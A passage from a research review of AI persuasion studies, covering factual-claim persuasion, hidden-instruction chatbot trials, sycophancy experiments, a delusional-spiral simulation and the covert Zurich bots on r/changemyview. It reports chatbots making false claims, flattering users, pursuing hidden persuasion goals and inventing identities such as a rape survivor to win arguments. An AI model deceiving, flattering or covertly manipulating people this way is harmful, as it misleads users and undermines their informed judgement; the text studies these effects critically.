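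Information-heavy persuasion also tended to be less accurate. In the *Science* experiments, a model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. For the GPT-4o of March 2025, the share of claims rated more accurate than not fell from 78% with other prompts to 62% with the factual prompt. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but 12.5 points less accurate, and the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

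Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would raise the effect to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with this combination contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, of which 30% (nearly seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

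The falsehoods do not seem to be what made the model persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the paper's senior authors, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep producing facts probably makes false claims because it runs short of good ones. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. However, this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

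A chatbot can be persuasive without being less accurate. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate and no less persuasive, and GPT-4 Turbo changed the minds of conspiracy believers with claims that were nearly all true.

### Voters, advertisements and expert persuaders

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences between candidates more than video advertisements usually do. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign. It also quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu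 and Alessandro Nai, who warn that such persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when the models are told to stay truthful.

Comparing a chatbot with advertisements from earlier studies is risky because the participants and settings differ, so Chen and colleagues tested both in one experiment. Conversations with four chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 points, while a video appeal by a real person raised it by 14. The video lasted a minute at most, whereas the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns. The conversations were therefore more effective as a whole, but not necessarily per minute of attention.

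A fairer contest gives a human the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched participants in real time with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. They recruited several kinds of human persuader:

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
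| Top tenth of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research, practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues everyone argued about, and the best of them could win £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After the coaching, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI's effect was about 13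 to 14 points, and none of the human persuaders did reliably better than it.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to about the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with an uncertainty interval of about 1.6 points either way.

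This is better evidence that volume matters than a correlation across prompts, because the researchers imposed the limit themselves. The limit also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, and it lowered ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by about half as much. But it changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. The interface may also have put the humans at a disadvantage, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer.

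Participants had little ability to detect false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

### How long the effect lasts

Most of the change in opinion disappears within months. In the first *Science* experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained after slightly more than a month.

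The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, the researchers asked participants to rate the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, and 2,782 did. On the issues they re-rated, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (uncertainty interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect was small, but it was 14% of the original, which suggests that the decay slows down, because a steady loss of 60% a month would leave only 1% after five months. This comparison is rough because the one-month figures come from different models and participants.

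Inattentive answers and attempts to please the researchers are standard worries about surveys, but neither easily explains opinions that stay changed for months. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may hear the same case many times, and these trials do not show whether that repetition would sustain or increase the effect.

### From opinions to actions

A shift on an opinion scale matters mostly if people later act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured both opinions and actions. They told chatbots to persuade people in the UK to sign petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to pig welfare, without revealing that aim. Participants could then sign a real petition. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on a separate page and agreed to receive updates from the organisation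 behind the petition.

A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in an experiment with 8,000 participants and by 19.7 points in a second one with 9,950. Participants also gave more money to the organisations. A rise of 12.8 percentage points means about 13 more signatures for every 100 people. On an opinion scale, by contrast, a 10-point rise in average agreement could come from everyone moving by 10 points or from one person in five moving by 50, and it doesn't measure how many people would act on their opinion.

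The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation between the two effects of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasive strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for gathering signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies.

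These correlations cannot rule out a moderate relationship. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the range is even wider with eight strategies. All eight strategies also increased signing by fairly similar amounts, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The evidence about factual information is more convincing because the results were similar in both experiments. Conditions in which people reported learning more changed opinions more, with correlations above 0.8, but did not produce more signatures.

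Part of the explanation may be that the conversations changed the opinions of some people and the actions of others. Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Someone who already agrees with a cause has little room to move on an opinion scale but may not have signed anything. Measuring only opinions would show almost no effect on this person, even if the chatbot had led them to sign.

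The opinion results of the other trials therefore cannot be converted into numbers of votes, donations or signatures, and the model or prompt that changes opinions most may not be the one that changes actions most. A small effect on opinions also does not rule out a large effect on behaviour. In the second petition experiment, average support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, while signing rose by nearly 20 percentage points.

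The contest with human experts shows that an AI can have a large effect on both beliefs and actions, though it was given different instructions for each. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

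Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus take very little effort or money. Few studies have tested whether a conversation could change a vote or a decision about vaccination. Some people who say they prefer a candidate may not vote for that candidate, so a change in stated preference doesn't establish a change in voting.

### What paid conversations leave out

These trials establish the effect of being assigned a chatbot told to persuade, not the influence of an ordinary assistant without such instructions. They also provide little evidence about how often persuasive conversations would happen if nobody paid for them.

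Participants in the *Science* experiments continued for seven turns on average, although they could have stopped after two for the same fee, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. But they had already signed up for a paid study. Hackenburg and colleagues write that the most important constraint on AI's influence may be whether people would choose to have long political discussions with it. They also note early evidence that the most persuasive conversations may be the hardest to bring about.

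The effect on a whole population depends on how many people have the conversation as well as how persuasive it is. If one adult in a hundred had a conversation that raised agreement by 10 points, and nobody else was affected, average agreement would rise by 0.1 points. People who chose to have the conversation might also respond differently from paid volunteers. If they already agreed with the chatbot's position, for example, the petition experiments suggest that the conversation would change few opinions but might get more people to act.

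## What replies change in ordinary use

People usually open a chatbot for things like a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, so if a reply changes their political opinions, it does so incidentally. To measure persuasion under these conditions, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) built a chatbot with a hidden political instruction and let people use it for whatever they liked.

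### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot ran on two commercial models and could search the web and hold spoken conversations. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to it, with small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

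- A control group of 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- Another 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing opinion of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone.
- The remaining 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion of UBI.

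The chatbot's hidden instruction was to mention UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was already writing about something like jobs, taxes or automation. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday worries about money. They expected nearly everyone in the second group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and some suggested questions about money to everyone's home screen. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned UBI at least once to 60% of the group, and in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

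In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI. The table gives the shift towards the side the chatbot argued, partly in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Uncertainty interval (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
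| Shift in a hypothetical vote on UBI (pp) | 1 | 21 |

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The 0.034 SD shift is an average over everyone in the group, including the 40% who never saw UBI mentioned. If the hidden instruction had no effect on those people, the average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 SD.

This division assumes that the instruction could change someone's opinion only through a conversation that mentioned UBI. The assumption would fail if, for example, the instruction also changed what the chatbot wrote about taxes in conversations that did not mention UBI. Velez and colleagues made a similar calculation but counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives 0.068 SD per person.

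The rarity of the hidden arguments explains only part of the tenfold gap in effect between hidden and open arguments. Correcting for it roughly doubles the hidden effect, but the effect of the open conversation was still five or six times as large. Length may be another reason, since the sentences naming UBI came to about 54 words in a typical conversation with hidden arguments and 212 in the open one.

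Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas a hidden argument might have been weeks old by the survey. The hidden instruction shifted opinion by 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD per exposed person, among people whose messages had given the chatbot an opening to mention UBI within a day of the survey. This suggests that some of the effect had faded in the others. But people who discuss the economy that close to a survey may differ from those who don't, and even 0.14 SD is only two-fifths of the open conversation's 0.36 SD.

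Another comparison gives no sign that extra hidden arguments changed opinions more. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Both averages are very low, so the comparison cannot show what fifty mentions would do.

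A chatbot can persuade people even when its purpose is hidden. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues had asked participants to discuss social media, while secretly telling the chatbot either to defend the platforms' effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, a difference that fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and close to zero after nine. The chatbot's instructions were secret in the UBI experiment too, but here the researchers had made sure that the subject came up.

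A company could tell its chatbot to raise a subject more often, but users might notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and news outlets soon reported it. Even the restrained UBI instruction made users slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased (by 0.12 SD) and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). They did not send noticeably fewer messages during the trial, but they were paid to keep talking, so it is hard to tell how many would otherwise have left.

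### The dispute over real-world influence

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies. Karthik Tadepalli takes a similar view in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), subtitled "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is much smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest.

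Usage figures support the point about attention. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

Tadepalli also argues that if AI persuasion were as powerful as the experiments suggest, its effects should be visible by now. This is weaker evidence, because a shift of 0.034 SD was barely detectable in a randomised trial with 2,566 people and would be invisible among the general public, where there is no control group.

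One reply to the sceptics is that an opinion on one policy is a narrow outcome. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that chatbots probably don't yet out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory, but defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships and shaping what people want or pay attention to. The UBI trial provides little evidence about this kind of influence. It found no clear change in people's trust in the chatbot or their attitudes to AI, but the hidden instruction was not aimed at either. The reply is fair, but it only identifies a gap in the evidence that trials of other outcomes have to fill.

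A second objection is that average effects hide larger effects on vulnerable users. The UBI trial could not have ruled this out. If one person in a hundred had moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else had moved, the average change would have been 0.01 SD, well within the margin of error. Velez and colleagues found a larger effect among people who already trusted the chatbot (0.060 SD) than among those who did not (0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

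The third reply is that small effects can matter when a chatbot has many users, and Velez and colleagues accept that an effect like theirs could matter in a close election. A shift of one percentage point would reverse a referendum closer than 51 to 49, though only if every voter used the chatbot. The one-point estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The estimate also combines opponents whom the chatbot argued into supporting UBI with supporters whom it argued out of it. A real campaign would push everyone the same way, and people who already agreed with it could not switch. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

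The sceptics therefore have the better evidence on hidden political persuasion. But their main argument, that politics seldom comes up, does not apply when users choose the subject and the chatbot influences them by answering.

### How an answer is worded

Even when a chatbot is checking a fact rather than promoting a side, its reply can vary in how much detail it gives and how sure it sounds. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested both with 304 people. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, then read an AI-written answer and rated it again. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer contained one fact and one source or several of each, and whether its tone was hesitant, neutral or very confident.

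To capture changes that stop short of a reversal, they defined

belief shift = a × (x₂ − x₁)

where x₁ and x₂ are the ratings before and after, and a is 1 if the answer supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Someone who goes from 70 to 60 after reading an opposing answer still thinks the claim is probably true, but has a belief shift of +10.

Detailed answers in a neutral tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also moved participants' ratings but reversed fewer opinions. Across all answers, participants switched to the AI's side in 21% of cases and became surer of a view the AI shared in 29%. In 19% they moved away from the AI's position, partly because they had misread which side it was on.

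Everyone in the study read an AI answer before the second rating, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Accuracy on the factual claims rose from 63% to 80%, but a second look alone might have improved it, and because the AI was always right, that improvement would look the same as the AI's influence. This is much less of a problem for the opinions, because the AI opposed participants half the time. If they had changed their minds at random, they would still have agreed with it in about 50% of cases, but agreement rose to 65%.

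### Memory and companionship

Many chatbots now keep information about their users, which could make each reply more influential. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this with 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, *Tailored to you*, 2026). One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a description of the user based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's received no background information.

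As the days passed, users in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation did not make closeness or perceived competence grow faster. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes over time to repeated exposure, but they had no group that went without a chatbot for five days. Only the comparisons between the three chatbots are randomised, and most found no difference.

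There were some exceptions. The rate at which people disclosed personal information grew faster with the chatbot that had memory, though they did not report this. Comfort with asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice fell among users of the chatbot with memory and the one without personalisation. The questionnaire group did not show the same fall, and ended the study more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation. Both personalised groups were also less willing to follow advice after the first day. The chatbot with memory had no stored information to use at that point, so the likely cause is its extra instructions on how to personalise replies.

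Some people use chatbots for company rather than advice. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Of these, 155 completed the study. The two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

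These results rule out only large average effects, because a trial with about 78 people per group can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 SD or more. The open conversation about UBI had a smaller effect than that.

Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a pattern within the Replika group. People who wanted connection more at the start were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and those who did so reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. The researchers suggest that the chatbot influences human relationships because users see it as humanlike. However, they did not randomise how humanlike it seemed, and the same people supplied both ratings. The correlation was weaker but still present among the people playing word games (0.33, against 0.52 for Replika), so some of it probably reflects how people answer questionnaires.

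### Flattering replies

Studies of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much, provide the clearest evidence that replies can change people even when they aren't meant to persuade. Training on users' reactions can produce sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common it is, giving 11 language models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models approved of the posters' actions in 51% of cases.

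In the experiments that followed, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Another 800 recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to side with the user about as often as leading commercial systems do or to disapprove.

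| Effect of a flattering reply, on scales from 1 to 7 | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 and +1.55 (two experiments) | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 and −1.04 | −0.49 |

People who read flattering replies were also less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person (50% compared with 75%). Yet they rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to return to it. Using a warmer tone or telling participants that a reply came from a person rather than an AI made no detectable difference to how far it swayed them.

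Cheng and colleagues found these effects across different ages, personalities and levels of experience with AI, which suggests that people don't have to be vulnerable to be influenced. The effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. Users ask for advice on a quarrel, so a chatbot doesn't have to work it into the conversation, as it would a hidden argument about UBI.

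The experiments compared flattery with criticism, not with neutral advice or no advice, so part of the gap of about one point in the live conversations might come from the critical chatbot making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral condition but found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The outcomes were intentions and ratings immediately after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether the participants later apologised.

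### How agreement could lead to delusion

Some users have developed bizarre beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed that the universe was false. The Human Line Project, a group that documents such cases, has collected almost 300 of them. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of these people would have developed delusions anyway, and an ethics board wouldn't approve an experiment that tried to induce them.

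Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a simulation instead. Their user is a mathematical model of someone who reasons perfectly, updating beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The user wants to know whether a statement is true, for instance that vaccines are safe. It is in fact true, but the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

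1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it, like a news story about a rare allergic reaction.
3. With probability π, the chatbot picks whatever reply best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make up a fact. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
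4. The user updates, on the assumption that the chatbot always reports facts at random.

Under this assumption, each reply multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of whichever side it supports. One misleading reply raises the user's belief in the falsehood from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. Reaching 99%, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral, takes 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π.

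With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), catastrophic spirals were very rare. They became more common as π (the rate of flattery) rose, with a clear increase even at π = 0.1. When the chatbot always flattered (π = 1), half the simulated users became convinced of the falsehood, and which half depended on the opinion they happened to state first. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of what the user had written, did less damage. Spirals arise without the chatbot favouring any particular belief, because the user's opinion determines which evidence it presents, and that evidence then strengthens the opinion.

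A chatbot that must tell the truth can still strengthen a false belief by choosing which of its two facts to report. When the user voices the false opinion, the chance that at least one fact supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, whereas an impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time. When the user voices the true opinion, the chance of a supporting fact is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. Given these probabilities, if the chatbot flatters whenever it can, its average reply strengthens the user's belief in the falsehood once that belief passes about 71%. Three more misleading facts than accurate ones are enough to move a user from 50% past that point. In the simulations, truthful flattery caused fewer catastrophic spirals than invented evidence did, but their number still rose with π.

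The user in these simulations reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated a second user who knows that the chatbot may flatter, and who estimates π from its replies while weighing the evidence. This user fared much better. When the chatbot invented evidence, spirals were more common than with an impartial chatbot only for π between 0.1 and 0.5, because above that range the user could easily detect the flattery. Flattery that used selected truths was harder to detect and misled this user more often than invented evidence did.

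If the second user starts at even odds and has an accurate picture of how the chatbot might behave, probability theory implies that their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery they considered possible. If that rate applied to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, it would still affect a large number of people. Real users may have a much less accurate picture. Torres came to suspect the chatbot of flattery and continued to spiral anyway.

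The simulated users have no friends, doctors or newspapers to consult, and they discuss one question for 100 rounds. The model therefore shows that selective agreement can be enough to mislead a careful reasoner, but not how often it misleads people. Cheng and colleagues' experiments confirm part of the loop in humans, since agreeable replies made people surer they were right. The experiments did not test whether people who become surer then write more one-sided messages and get more one-sided replies.

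## The unauthorised experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview who, unlike participants in the persuasion trials described so far, had not agreed to take part in a study. The researchers ran accounts that posed as ordinary members and told the forum's moderators only after they had finished collecting data.

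### The forum and its deltas

On r/changemyview, someone posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. Every direct reply has to challenge at least part of the opinion. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a delta (Δ), the mathematical symbol for change. The forum displays each member's delta count beside their name, so a delta is also a mark of status.

Posters say publicly when a comment has changed their view, which gives researchers a measure of persuasion without a questionnaire.

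### How the bots produced a comment

The researchers never published their names. They described their method in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, and had registered the study's design in advance. Each comment went through six steps:

1. A language model with web search screened new posts and dropped any that required knowledge of events after December 2023, where the training data of one of the models ended.
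2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. The randomisation was stratified, meaning that the software took account of each post's topic and readability so that every condition got a similar mix.
3. In the "personalised" condition only, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
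4. The software generated 16 candidate replies. In the "generic" condition, the models saw only the post, while in the personalised condition they also saw the guesses about the poster. Both conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In the "community-aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on older comments that had won deltas.
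5. A model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament. With 16 entrants, that takes four rounds and 15 comparisons.
6. The winning reply appeared on the forum after a random delay, typically of about 15 minutes. The researchers write that one of them checked every comment for harmful content.

The prompt for the profiling step falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

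### How many deltas the bots earned

The researchers reported results for 478 posts. They also ranked each condition against individual members who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Members of this group who had already earned at least 30 deltas counted as "experts".

| Condition | Comments earning a delta | Uncertainty interval | Did better than (all users) | Did better than (experts) |
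|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | | |

These rates seem hard to reconcile with the totals for the whole experiment. In a Reddit comment quoted in Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, the researchers reported 137 deltas. The bots had made 1,783 comments, a success rate of only 7.7%.

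The two figures cover different sets of comments. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the rates in the table imply roughly 70 deltas on the 478 posts. The other 67 or so must have come from comments that the analysis left out, which were less successful on average. Some of these were on deleted posts. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts when they wrote the abstract, and they discarded the 583 that had since been deleted.

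Other comments were not in the analysis at all. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), a study of the archive that the moderators released, reports 1,532 comments across 1,515 threads, so the bots commented in at least 450 threads beyond the 1,061 in the analysis. The experimenters wrote their abstract while the experiment was still running, which may account for some of these.

Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that Reddit had also "shadow-banned" 21 of the researchers' 34 initial accounts within two weeks. Other members could no longer see what these accounts posted, so the hidden comments could not win deltas.

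The better estimate of how often all the operation's comments succeeded is 7.7%. The 17% and 18% figures describe only the two best versions, on posts that survived. Even 7.7% is nearly three times the human rate, but that doesn't settle whether the bots were better than people at persuasion.

### What the random assignment can support

The researchers randomised posts among the three AI conditions, so the study was a real experiment only for comparisons between them. With about 160 posts in each condition, personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, with an uncertainty interval from roughly −7 to +10, so guessing a poster's age and politics may have made replies much more persuasive, made no difference or made them less persuasive. In the much larger trials by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personal information added less than half a point, which is better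 evidence on this question.

The community-aligned replies did worse than the generic ones by about 8 points. This difference is probably real, though only just distinguishable from zero. It is a little surprising that training on winning comments would halve the success rate. One possible explanation is that winning depends partly on the person being persuaded, which may also explain the small gain from imitating successful conversations in the *Science* experiments. Another is that this condition used a single model while the others used three, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

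Deletion weakens even these randomised comparisons, because it happened after the bots had commented. Suppose two conditions start with 350 posts each, and each earns 29 deltas on posts that survive. If 160 posts survive in the first and 200 in the second, their success rates would be 18% and 14.5%, although the replies did equally well. The researchers did not report how many posts each condition lost. Deletion may well have been related to the outcome. The forum expects posters to answer challenges within three hours, and a poster who never answers is unlikely to award a delta. If no deleted post had produced a delta, the average success rate over all 1,061 posts would fall from about 15% to 6.6%.

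The comparison with humans is purely observational. No coin toss decided whether a poster heard from a bot or a person, and the two kinds of comment differed in several ways besides their authorship:

- The bots answered only posts that passed the filter, which excluded arguments about recent news. People answered whatever they liked.
- Each bot comment was the best of 16 drafts in the judgement of another model, whereas the human average includes careless one-liners.
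- The bots answered early. The researchers write that their results held when they controlled for the time between post and comment, which deals with this difference if the adjustment was adequate.

The ranking against individual members partly addresses the complaint about one-liners, since the experts were practised debaters who had won many deltas, though they too chose which posts to answer.

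Even if human and AI comments had been alike in all these respects, comparing them would not show whether the bots changed any minds that the forum would not have changed anyway. Several people often make the same point in a thread, and the poster may reward whoever made it first. A bot that comments after 15 minutes could collect a delta that a person would otherwise have won an hour later for the same argument. To measure the bots' added effect, the researchers needed a randomly chosen group of posts on which no bot commented.

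Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned participants in their contest between AI and expert persuaders, so it is better evidence than the Zurich experiment that AI can out-argue people. It makes the direction of the Zurich result more believable, but it does not support the factor of three to six that the Zurich researchers reported and the press repeated.

### What a delta measures

A delta is weaker evidence of a changed belief than it may appear. The researchers' own example is a thread on whether teachers of high-demand subjects should earn more. The poster thanks one commenter for pointing out overlooked factors and awards a delta, then awards another to someone who argues for raising all teachers' pay. In neither reply does the poster seem to abandon their original view. Posters can give a delta for a partial concession, and on a forum devoted to open-mindedness, giving one is also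 polite. Unlike the persuasion trials, the Zurich study has no ratings of agreement and no follow-up, so nobody can convert its 18% into points on an opinion scale.

Deltas also measure only the original poster's change of view, although other members read the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed report that the forum's members objected that some of the readers or posters may themselves have been bots.

### Invented lives

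The bots often argued from experiences they could not have had. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes bots that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, wrote as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and mentioned working at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* adds one that posed as a former surrogate mother in a thread about banning paid surrogacy.

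Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label all 1,532 archived comments. It labelled 43% as containing an invented social, professional or personal identity and 65% as appealing to first-hand experience. They checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and saw no systematic errors.

Jaidka and Ahmed also report that the bots were more combative than people on the forum, disagreeing in 93% of comments, and cited outside sources more often. This comparison is less reliable because the human figures come from earlier studies rather than the same threads, and because the forum requires direct replies to a post to disagree with it.

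False testimony was therefore part of the treatment, and the success rates measure the combined effect of the arguments and the lies. Separating them would require comparing comments with and without an invented identity, but this comparison would not be randomised, because the models determined which comments included one. The archive does not record which condition a comment belonged to, so it cannot show whether personalised replies contained more lies than the others. A comment that persuaded someone with an invented account of rape was plainly manipulative. This is less obvious for a comment that earned its delta with a sound argument about teachers' pay, though its reader was still wrong about who had written it.

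### From ethics review to public exposure

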